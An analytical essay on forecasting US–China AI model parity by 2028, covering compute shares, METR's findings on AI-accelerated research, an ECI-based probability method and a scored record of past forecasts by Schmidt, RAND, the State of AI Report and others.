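AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) starts with compute rather than trend lines, which leave out causes. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, progress accelerates sharply, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. But many companies share each country's chips. Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent.

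In the scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and gives a single national project 10 per cent of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The United States as a whole has five times as much compute as China, but its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that gap puts the Chinese project about three to five and a half months behind, which is close to the group's forecast.

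| Assumption | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| National shares of compute stay near 75, 15 and 10 per cent through 2027. | Roughly true. About 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent in China, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. |
| Washington continues to enforce chip controls poorly. | Largely true until November 2026, when the rule on rented chips took effect. It is too early to judge enforcement of that rule. |
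| China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027. | No clear sign of this. Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still compete with one another. |
| American companies do not pool their compute. | True. |
| Methods leak quickly between laboratories. | Probably true, though American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. |
| Electricity is not a major obstacle for American companies by 2027 or 2028. | Uncertain, because connecting data centres to the grid takes a long time. |
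| AI begins to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027 or 2028. | May have started in 2026. |

The forecast has been slightly too favourable to China so far. China's lag on the ECI averaged about seven months in the first eight months of 2026, though it was shorter after Kimi K3 came out.

However, the most important assumption, that China would pool its chips, has not come true. Without pooling, the same reasoning gives a much longer lag of about 13 months for a Chinese laboratory with 3 per cent of the world's compute, if the American leader has 15 per cent. The forecast therefore came close partly for the wrong reason. Methods leak between laboratories, partly through staff who change employers, and this probably did more to keep the lag short than the group's calculation implies.

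AI Futures Project also considers whether Chinese talent could make up for the lack of chips. In its model, having a thousand times as much research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

That conclusion is too strong. If a thousandfold increase in talent produces a 25-fold gain, the exponent for researchers is about 0.47 in the formula from economics that combines researchers and compute. Two to four times as many researchers would then make Chinese research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. With a fifth of America's compute, China would progress at 60 to 80 per cent of the American rate, compared with about 40 per cent without the extra researchers.

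The group's longer forecast depends on how strongly export controls are enforced. If enforcement is weak, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If enforcement is strong, it expects a large lead that lasts until 2035 or later. In neither case does China match the United States in 2028. The group adds that China will be in a strong position if the sharp acceleration in AI progress does not come until the 2030s, because Chinese chipmakers will have had time to catch up.

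A model's inputs can also build in the result that China catches up. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated how AI would affect the two countries' economic output and found that China might converge with the United States or partly surpass it. They modelled each country's level of AI as an S-shaped curve, with a growth rate of 0.38 for China and 0.30 for the United States. They based the Chinese rate on the spread of the internet in China between 2001 and 2011, and chose a lower American rate because a smaller share of American organisations than Chinese ones had adopted generative AI.

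The midpoint of the Chinese curve comes two years after the American one, but the Chinese curve is steeper, so the two must cross 12.5 years into the simulation. The midpoint dates suggest that the simulation starts in 2020, which would put the crossing around 2032. This follows from the growth rates alone, before the simulation produces any results. It is weak evidence about the best models, since how fast people adopt a technology is a poor guide to how fast laboratories improve it.

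### If AI speeds up AI research

The straight-line projections above all assume that progress continues at its recent pace. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and found evidence that the pace is changing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

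Public scores partly support a doubled American slope. On the ECI, Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI and Google during that time. The American frontier gained only about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5. Forecasters should therefore treat a doubled slope as a possibility rather than the present trend.

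METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A lag in months converts to a difference in task length as follows:

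leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of seven months, the leader can do tasks 3.9 times as long as the follower can. The best public models can do tasks of about 27 hours, so a model seven months behind would manage about seven hours. The ratio would be 3.4 with the doubling time of about four months that scaling01 used in July. The same lag in months therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up.

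The effect on a 2028 forecast depends on whether China speeds up too. The next table applies each pair of rates starting from the July 2026 ECI scores.

| American gain (points a year) | Chinese gain (points a year) | Gap at the end of 2028 | Lag at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 28 | 14 | 40 points | 17 months |
| 28 | 21 | 22 points | 10 months |
| 28 | 28 | 5 points | 2 months |

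If only American progress doubles, the lag is within the 12-to-24-month range of Anthropic's first scenario. If progress doubles in both countries, the lag in months halves even though China gains no points on the United States. A forecast that defines parity in months could then come true only because both countries are progressing faster.

Progress might also keep accelerating. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz writes that, on a simple extrapolation, AI systems will fully automate their own improvement in less than a year, and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. On that timetable, the lag during 2027 would matter more than the lag at the end of 2028.

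Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the second step. He takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments cancels most of the benefit of extra AI labour, but compute could still become the limit later. Some improved methods may also work only in larger training runs.

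METR's findings are on balance a reason to lower the probability of parity by 2028, because the country with more compute has the advantage whether or not compute becomes the limit on AI progress. If it does, the American lead in chips will matter more. If it doesn't, the number of AI systems each country can run as researchers will matter, and that also depends on chips.

### Whether followers speed up too

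The main objection is that Chinese laboratories can also use AI for research. scaling01 points out that researchers need efficient low-level code to test new ideas quickly, and that Kimi K3 wrote it as well as Fable 5. If a model of a given ability speeds up research equally in both countries, Chinese progress follows the American path after a fixed delay. The gap in points then grows as the pace increases, but the lag in months stays the same, and copying proven methods could shorten it.

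Acceleration would lengthen the lag only if the same model helped Chinese researchers less than American ones, or if American laboratories kept more of their methods secret. The model is likely to help Chinese researchers less because China has fewer chips. There is also some evidence of greater secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which also suggests that it sees its methods as worth copying.

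Distillation also seems to be getting harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the delay was partly due to more effective safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If that is true, the restrictions are delaying Zhipu's largest model while encouraging the company to use compute more efficiently.

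Slower releases would make parity by 2028 much harder. If the American frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year, a Chinese laboratory starting from Kimi K3's score would need about 40 more points to match it at the end of 2028. Kimi K3 scored six points higher than Kimi K2.6. If Moonshot keeps to its usual six-month interval, it would have four major releases in that time and need an average gain of ten points from each. If the interval grows to twelve months, as Moonshot fears, it would have only two and need an average of 20 points from each.

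### Prediction markets and expert opinion

Forecasts from markets and experts can reflect things that a trend line leaves out, such as a new law or a rumoured model. However, none of the best-known forecasts covers parity between the best models in 2028. The Kalshi and Polymarket questions end with 2026, Lin Junyang's estimate of under 20 per cent is for a Chinese lead in 2029 or later, and the Metaculus question for 2028 is about compute. There does not seem to be any large survey of AI researchers about the probability of Chinese parity by 2028 on a defined measure.

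Kalshi's price put the chance of a Chinese model ranking first before 2027 at 12 per cent. Extending that price to the end of 2028 gives only a range, from 12 to 47 per cent. The price covered about half a year, and there are five half-years between mid-2026 and the end of 2028. If each had a separate 12 per cent chance, the chance of a Chinese model ranking first at least once would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47 per cent. But the periods are not independent, since the chip shortage that holds Chinese laboratories back in one half-year will probably do so in the next. If the same causes decided all five, the chance would stay at 12 per cent. The price also concerns a single day in first place, which is much easier to achieve than lasting parity.

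Even well-informed people can find near-term forecasts difficult. Before Epoch AI published Kimi K3's ECI score, scaling01 would have guessed 156 to 157 points, another commentator guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's readers expected 158 to 159. The published score was 157.3. The guesses were close, but they spanned three points for a model that already existed, and the entire gap between the United States and China was about five points.

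### Turning the methods into a probability

A forecaster can combine these methods without choosing a single date. The following procedure uses the ECI, but it works for any measure on which a gap of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

1. Fix the question. In this example, it is whether the best released Chinese model will score at least as high as the best released American one on 31 December 2028.
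2. Take the latest gap on that measure. The example uses 5.2 points, from July 2026. The autumn's American releases may have widened it, so the calculation needs repeating when newer scores are available.
3. Choose several values for the difference between American and Chinese progress, each with a reason behind it.
4. Estimate the uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval of 13 to 18 points implies a standard error of about 1.5 points a year for one slope. For the difference between two slopes, the error is about 2.1 points a year, which grows to five points over two and a half years. Another three points is a reasonable allowance for errors in the scores and the timing of releases. Adding the two as squares gives √(5² + 3²), or about six points.
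5. Calculate the chance of parity in each case, give each case a weight and add up the results.

The formulas for the last step are

expected gap = present gap + (American gain − Chinese gain) × years

chance of parity = Φ(−expected gap ÷ uncertainty)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. It is 50 per cent when the expected gap is zero and 16 per cent when the expected gap equals the uncertainty.

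| Case | Expected gap at the end of 2028 | Chance of parity |
|---|---|---|
| China gains two points a year on the United States, as in the more hopeful trend lines | 0 points | 48 per cent |
| Both countries progress at the same rate | 5 points | 20 per cent |
| China loses two points a year because of tighter chip rules | 10 points | 5 per cent |
| AI research speeds up more in the United States, and China loses seven points a year | 22 points | Under 1 per cent |

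The weights are a matter of judgement, so it helps to try more than one set. Someone who doubts that the chip rules will work might give the four cases weights of 40, 40, 15 and 5 per cent, for an overall chance of 28 per cent. Someone who takes METR's findings and the new rules more seriously might choose 10, 30, 30 and 30 per cent, for an overall chance of 12 per cent. An honest joint forecast would give the range of 12 to 28 per cent and both sets of weights.

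The probability also depends on how parity is defined. If it means a gap of no more than 3.5 points, which is three months of progress at 14 points a year, the chance in the second case rises from 20 to 39 per cent. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore publish probabilities that differ by a factor of two because they define parity differently.

The bell curve leaves out some large shocks, such as China pooling its chips in one project or a war over Taiwan cutting off American companies' main source of advanced chips. A forecaster who takes such events seriously should add them as separate cases, each with its own probability and expected gap.

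Evidence from 2027 should change the probabilities assigned to these cases. The first two become more likely if a Chinese model reaches 161 points by March and Zhipu releases GLM-5.5 in the first quarter. The last two become more likely if Moonshot's next major release takes a year, or if the frontier gains well over 14 points a year and only American models keep up.

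## How earlier forecasts about American and Chinese AI turned out

Any probability given for 2028 depends on judgement, so it helps to know how similar judgements have turned out. Forecasters have been predicting dates for China's rise in AI since at least 2017, and several of those dates have passed.

A reader needs a forecast's exact wording, deadline, measure and outcome to score it. A forecast can be true, false, not yet due, or impossible to score because the wording is too vague or the data are missing. Many people who made forecasts about AI models didn't name a measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Arena's text ranking are the fairest tests of their forecasts because both cover the whole period since 2023.

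When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual score is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Someone who gives 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A good forecaster who says 70 per cent will still be wrong three times in ten. None of the forecasters below gave a probability, so their forecasts can only be marked right or wrong. A single failure is weak evidence against a person who said "likely".

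### The 2017 plan and Eric Schmidt's dates

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released a national AI plan with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, summarised the plan at a conference, and his summary became one of the best-known forecasts about Chinese AI.

| Year | State Council's target | Schmidt's summary |
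|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels"; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level; core industry above 400 billion yuan | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | China is "the world's primary AI innovation center"; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

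Schmidt's version is stronger than the original, especially for 2025, but he attributed the dates to the Chinese government. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he adds that the government "said that".

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue while China caught up "extremely quickly", so that in five years the two would be "at the same level, possibly". He found it "hard to see how China would have passed us" by then.

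Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Beijing's target as Schmidt's own prediction. The article quotes him as saying that the US lead would last five years "and then" China would catch up. The CNAS transcript has no "then", and in it China catches up within the five years. CNAS edited the transcript for clarity, so it is hard to know which version is closer to what he said, but the article omits his remark that the two countries would be level in five years.

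The five-year period in Schmidt's forecast ended in November 2022. Six months later, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model on Arena by more than 300 points, so his forecast of parity was wrong for language models. He was right that China would not pass the United States by then.

Schmidt wanted Washington to spend more on research and admit more foreign scientists. Fortune (2020) reported that he had invested in AI start-ups, owned a large stake in Alphabet, and appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance. Warnings like his are hard to score fairly, even when the speaker has no financial interest, because they are meant to make people act to keep them from coming true.

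The State Council's targets raise a different problem, because the government can spend money to reach them and can decide what counts as reaching them. There is no agreed measure of being "in step" with advanced levels in 2020, and the evidence from around that date is mixed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China contributed to 31 per cent of the papers at 13 leading AI conferences in 2019, and the United States to 51 per cent. But the two countries were level that year in the most-cited 5 per cent of all AI publications.

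China met the 2025 target for technology, but the target was easy to meet because it required a lead in only "some technologies". Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in December 2024, which is enough to meet it. The plan also described China as already leading the world in voice and visual recognition in 2017, so by the government's account China had met part of the target before it was set. The industry target is more precise. Official Chinese figures, which use the government's own definition of the industry, put the core industry above 500 billion yuan in 2023.

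The plan was more useful as an assessment of China's weaknesses, among which it listed core algorithms, high-end chips and original theory. Nine years later, chips are still the main constraint Chinese developers complain about.

### Kai-Fu Lee's estimates by type of AI

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee divided AI into four types and estimated how capability in each was split between China and the United States, both at the time and five years later. He expected China to go from even with the United States to a 60–40 lead in internet AI, such as recommendation systems, and to widen its lead in perception AI, such as face recognition, from 60–40 to 80–20. He expected a 90–10 American lead in autonomous AI, such as self-driving cars, to shrink to 50–50, and the United States to stay ahead only in business AI, by 70–30.

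Lee's separate estimates for four types of AI are more informative than a single date because China could be ahead in one type and behind in another. But he did not say what a 60–40 lead consists of, so nobody can check whether it existed in 2023. His categories also dated quickly, because by 2023 most of the argument about who led in AI was about large language models, which do not fit neatly into any of the four.

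### Highly cited papers

The most precise early forecast came from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, in March 2019. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million AI papers published by the end of 2018. They ranked each year's papers by citations, worked out each country's share of the most-cited ones, and extended the trends from the last five years in straight lines. China's line passed that of the United States in 2019 for the top 50 per cent of papers, in early 2020 for the top 10 per cent and in 2025 for the top 1 per cent.

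Cady and Etzioni had to assign papers to countries by rough rules. For instance, they treated an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, so Alibaba counted as American. They found that this mattered little, since under 2 per cent of Chinese papers had an author with a .com address.

The forecast for the top 10 per cent came true about a year early. Nikkei Asia's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* describes a count made with the publisher Elsevier, in which China passed the United States in 2019. In 2021 China had 7,401 papers in this group, about 70 per cent more than the United States. Nikkei and Elsevier selected papers by some 800 keywords, while Cady and Etzioni used a database's subject labels, so the count's agreement with the forecast does not come from using the same data. CSET found parity in the top 5 per cent in 2019, which also suggests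 that China was ahead of the forecast.

This was a fairly easy forecast, though, because the gap was already small. In 2018 the American share of the top 10 per cent was 29 per cent and the Chinese share was 26.5 per cent. Even so, Lee doubted the forecast, telling reporters that "the time horizon is farther out" (TechNode, *China may overtake the US with the best AI research in just*, 2019).

The forecast for the top 1 per cent should be due by now, but it is hard to settle. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, finds that China has recently taken the lead in high-impact papers as well as in volume. But the United States was still slightly ahead in Stanford HAI's count of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, a much smaller group than the top 1 per cent, which would have held about 1,430 papers in 2018. Papers from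 2025 have also had little time to collect citations. China has probably passed the United States in the top 1 per cent, given how far ahead it was in the top 10 per cent by 2021, but confirming this would take a count that uses the original threshold.

In September 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative tried to set up a formal test by asking how many papers in the top 1 per cent China would have for each American one over the next three years. An administrator voided the question without a result because the data set was no longer available for 2022 onwards.

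### Forecasts that Chinese models would catch up

After ChatGPT made language models famous, forecasters began comparing the two countries' models instead of their research papers. Shortly before that, in September 2022, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that Schmidt chairs, warned that the years from 2025 to 2030 would decide whether the United States or China led in technologies including AI. The outcome depends partly on what Washington does, and the period has four years left.

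In an August 2024 report, ITIF forecast that parity was "only a matter of time" but gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. Hodan Omaar, the report's author, added that the United States might "soon" be copying China if the trend continued. This has partly happened with open-weight models, since developers in many countries now build on Qwen and other Chinese models. At the frontier, Chinese developers still do most of the copying, through distillation.

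RAND made a much more specific forecast, which failed. In a commentary that ChinaTalk first published on 29 April 2025, RAND said China would "likely match" American model capabilities "this year". At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was 8.6 points behind on the ECI, or about eight months. On Arena, DeepSeek-R1 had come within five points of the top in February 2025, before the forecast, but the American lead had grown to 39 points by March 2026.

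In October 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", and gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples. Air Street Press, which publishes the report, shortened the prediction to say that a Chinese laboratory "tops a global leaderboard". A year later the State of AI Report counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had come first in a single Arena task ranking.

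However, the same edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), calls the frontier "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google". Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index and Google led Arena, the two overall rankings that the prediction had given as examples. The report's graders had been stricter the year before. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh remarks that they gave themselves five out of ten when they could have claimed seven or eight.

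Blablová and Rahman made a narrower forecast, that the next generation of Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth. This also failed, because Huawei's next chip reached only half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300.

### Forecasts that China would stay behind

In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans overrated Chinese AI. They put Chinese language models two or three years behind the best American ones and said Chinese developers depended on American research and chips. They were responding to the claim that regulating AI would let China take the lead, and did not say when the gap would grow or shrink.

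Their estimate can be checked against GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. If the lag were two or three years, a Chinese model would have passed GPT-4 between March 2025 and March 2026. One passed it on the ECI in May 2024, after 14 months, so the estimate was probably too long. However, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University later said that the lag had been two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

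Many supporters of export controls expected the gap to widen for a different reason. They thought the controls would hold China back more as training runs grew, but they seldom said how large the gap would be or by when. In September 2022, a few weeks before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan called for keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, which was a goal rather than a forecast.

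RAND's commentary makes a careful version of this argument. The largest AI training runs used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands in 2025, and China would need perhaps 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. A larger cluster uses more electricity and is harder to run, so export controls "may eventually bite harder". This forecast can't be scored because "eventually" sets no deadline.

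In June 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Huawei alone made about four times as many.

Recorded Future judged that China was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, but "sustainably" needs a definition before anyone can score the forecast.

### What DeepSeek's releases changed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons step by step, in January 2025. V3 passed the best American open-weight model on Arena. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, a little over four months after OpenAI first showed that kind of model. State of AI gives three of DeepSeek's published scores. The last column converts the differences into numbers of tasks.

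| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 | R1's lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 mathematics problems) | 79.8% | 79.2% | 0.2 |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 programming tasks) | 49.2% | 48.9% | 1.5 |

R1 was close to o1 on these tests, but its leads are too small to show that it was better. R1 scores slightly below o1 on the ECI, which draws on more tests.

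Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate was the most clearly affected, because nineteen months after their article a Chinese model was at most a few months behind American ones by any common measure. Their point about China's dependence on American research held up better. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that models could improve greatly by reasoning for longer, and DeepSeek reproduced the result.

Later evidence supported the direction of ITIF's forecast, but not parity itself. Schmidt's forecast began to look too early rather than simply wrong, because Chinese models came close to parity with American ones on Arena about 27 months after his five-year deadline. That near-parity lasted only until the next American releases.

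R1 was widely taken as proof that export controls had failed, but the controls Washington had written were not very strict. According to RAND, errors in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, which "enabled DeepSeek's rise". RAND also describes a larger leak, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company until September 2024. RAND estimated that these could provide as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100s. That figure may be high, since it exceeds ChinaTalk's later central estimate for all Chinese-made chips.

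A supporter of controls can therefore argue that DeepSeek's example doesn't show how well controls without these gaps would work. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the original forecast. Someone who predicted in 2022 that controls would create a wide American lead was also predicting, whether or not they said so, that the government would enforce them well, so poor enforcement was one way the forecast could go wrong.

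If RAND is also right that a country with few chips can still concentrate enough of them on one model, R1 does not show that the controls were failing. But the theory would then be consistent with both a small gap and a large gap between the two countries' models. A fairer test would be to predict something that the theory says controls do affect, such as how many Chinese companies can afford to train a leading model.

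### The results together

The table sorts 18 forecasts by direction. It counts separate targets by the same forecaster separately, and leaves out the AI Futures Project's scenario.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **China catches up or leads** | | |
| State Council: technology in step with advanced levels | 2020 | Cannot be scored |
| State Council: some technologies at a world-leading level | 2025 | True, but an easy target |
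| State Council: core industry above 400 billion yuan | 2025 | True on official figures |
| State Council: world's primary AI innovation centre | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Schmidt: the two countries "at the same level, possibly" | November 2022 | Failed for language models |
| Lee: China ahead in two types of AI and level in a third | 2023 | Cannot be scored |
| Cady and Etzioni: China ahead in the top 10 per cent of papers | 2020 | True, about a year early |
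| Cady and Etzioni: China ahead in the top 1 per cent of papers | 2025 | Cannot be scored yet, probably true |
| Special Competitive Studies Project: leadership at stake | 2030 | Not yet due |
| ITIF: "only a matter of time" | None | Cannot be scored |
| RAND: China likely to match American models | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Blablová and Rahman: Chinese chips level in memory bandwidth | Next chip generation | Failed |
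| State of AI Report: a Chinese laboratory first on a major ranking | October 2026 | True as worded |
| **China stays behind** | | |
| Schmidt: China will not have passed the United States | November 2022 | True |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding: Chinese models two or three years behind | None | Cannot be scored as a forecast; too long as an estimate |
| Supporters of export controls: a wide gap | None | Cannot be scored |
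| Commerce Department: 200,000 Chinese AI chips | 2025 | Failed |
| Recorded Future: China unlikely to surpass sustainably | 2030 | Not yet due |

Half of the forecasts have been settled, and of those, five came true and four failed. Four of the seven settled forecasts of Chinese success came true, as did one of the two settled forecasts of a continuing American lead, so neither side has a clearly better record.

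The successes are less impressive than their number would imply. The State Council defined its own industry target, the State of AI Report's forecast needed only a win on one task ranking, and Schmidt's second claim needed only some of a large American lead to remain. Cady and Etzioni's projection for the top 10 per cent is the only success that was precise, outside the forecasters' influence and doubted by others at the time.

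### Countable outputs and leadership

Forecasts about countable things, such as papers, chips and revenue, have had a result more often than forecasts about capability or leadership, but they have not been more accurate. Four of the five forecasts about countable things have a result, and two of those four came true. Five of the 13 about capability or leadership have a result, and three of those five came true. Forecasts about countable things ought to do better on both measures, because they follow steady trends and leave less room for argument.

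Papers differ from chips because the number of highly cited papers depends on thousands of researchers whose careers change slowly. In CSET's figures for 13 top conferences, China's share of papers rose steadily between 2010 and 2019, by two percentage points a year, while the American share fell by almost half a point a year. Extending both trends would have China passing the United States in early 2027. In the Carnegie Endowment's count of authors at NeurIPS, one of those conferences, China had passed the United States by 2025. This is again earlier than the trend suggested, though counting authors at one conference is not the same as counting papers at 13.

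Chip production depends on a few factories, on stockpiles that companies keep secret and on rules that governments change. The Commerce Department's forecast was off by a factor of four, even though half the year was already over when it was made. Forecasts about the best model are more like forecasts about chips than forecasts about papers, because one laboratory's release can change the answer in a day.

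### Whether the dates slipped

The two forecasts that set a date for Chinese models to match American ones, Schmidt's and RAND's, both set it too early. In research papers, however, China progressed faster than forecast. Anyone who took this progress as a sign that Chinese models would soon catch up would therefore have expected parity too early.

The expected date has also moved later, by about eight years between 2017 and 2026. In 2017 Schmidt thought parity possible in five years. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought a Chinese company could lead within three to five years, and in October Bloomberg Intelligence expected joint leadership by 2030. The comparison is loose because these are different forecasters using different definitions.

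Forecasts about policy can also get the timing wrong. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year, and in 2019 it marked the prediction as a miss. By 2022 the United States had banned sales of advanced AI chips to China, and RAND counts the limits on using TSMC among the central controls. The prediction came true late, and a forecast tied to 2028 that did the same would still have failed.

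### Whether forecasters extended the latest news

Four forecasts about models are recent enough to compare with the gap measured at the time. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote three months after the release of GPT-4, when the gap on Arena was at its largest. The gap then narrowed, and their estimate proved too long. RAND wrote three months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, when the gap was close to its smallest, and expected parity within eight months, but the gap then widened.

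The other two forecasts went against the measurements at the time. In August 2024, ITIF predicted that China would catch up. The lag on the ECI had peaked at 14 months three months earlier, and it shrank sharply over the five months after the prediction. The State of AI Report made its prediction in October 2025, when Chinese laboratories were losing ground, and Kimi K3 narrowly fulfilled it nine months later.

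The pattern appears on both sides but not in every case, and four cases are too few to show that going against the news is a good strategy. It might be one, because the gap rises and falls with individual releases, so an unusually large or small gap will tend to be followed by a more ordinary one. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who assumed that China would stay about as far behind as it had been on average since 2023 would have predicted a lag of seven months, which was the average for the first eight months of 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecast of three to six months was also fairly close.

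### How much a small and famous sample can show

Even if the nine forecasts were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent. The sample is not random, because people remember forecasts that came from someone important, had a striking headline or turned out right, and forget the rest. Schmidt's forecast is famous largely because journalists attributed the Chinese government's dates to him.

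Forecasters also tend to advertise their successes. Benaich's introduction to the 2026 report mentions three past predictions, all correct, including one from 2024 that an open-source model would surpass o1. The report's website is more useful because it lists all the predictions. The report's authors have graded 69 since 2018, most of them made only a year ahead. Of these, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partial ones.

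Six of the 69 predictions mention China, and two of those were hits. One was the prediction about rankings, and the other, from 2018, was that a Chinese laboratory would make "a significant research breakthrough". The authors graded the second a hit because Chinese teams had won a video-recognition competition and trained an image-recognition model in four minutes. Both predictions were loosely worded. The four misses concerned company takeovers, start-up funding and the trade war, so they help little in judging a forecast about models.

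For the question of parity at the frontier by a fixed date, the relevant record shrinks to Schmidt and RAND, and both were wrong. A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 25 per cent after no successes in two attempts. That figure mostly reflects the rule's starting point of 50 per cent before any evidence, and three more failures would lower it to 14 per cent. A base rate drawn from more than a handful of cases has to come from outside AI.

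## How forecasts of one country overtaking another have fared in other fields

There are too few forecasts about AI models to calculate a base rate, but other fields offer more cases. The main ones below come from economics, chipmaking, computing and science. In each, someone published a date or a target in advance, and the result is known or nearly certain. Nobody prominent seems to have forecast when China would take the lead in electric vehicles or solar panels, but they are included because the sample would otherwise be almost all failures.

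### China's economy

In December 2020 the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, forecast that China's economy would pass America's in 2028. The comparison was in dollars, and the date was five years earlier than Cebr had expected a year before (Burden, 2020, *U.S. economy to drop to No. 2 earlier due to pandemic*). According to NDTV, Cebr starts from International Monetary Fund data and uses its own model to project growth, inflation and exchange rates. It assumed that China's economy would grow by 5.7 per cent a year (Arab News, 2020, *China projected to overtake US as world's biggest economy in 2028*).

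Cebr has changed the date in every edition since.

| Forecast made at the end of | China passes the United States in | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2033 | 14 |
| 2020 | 2028 | 8 |
| 2021 | 2030 | 9 |
| 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| 2023 | 2037 | 14 |
| 2024 | Not within 15 years | More than 15 |
| 2025 | 2045 | 20 |

Cebr's forecast date moved five years closer after one unusual year, then 17 years further away. Cebr attributed the delay to China's zero-Covid policy and trade tensions in its *World Economic League Table 2023* (2022), and to the property sector and weak domestic demand in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition gives an earlier date than the previous edition implied, mainly because Cebr has lowered its forecast for the American economy.

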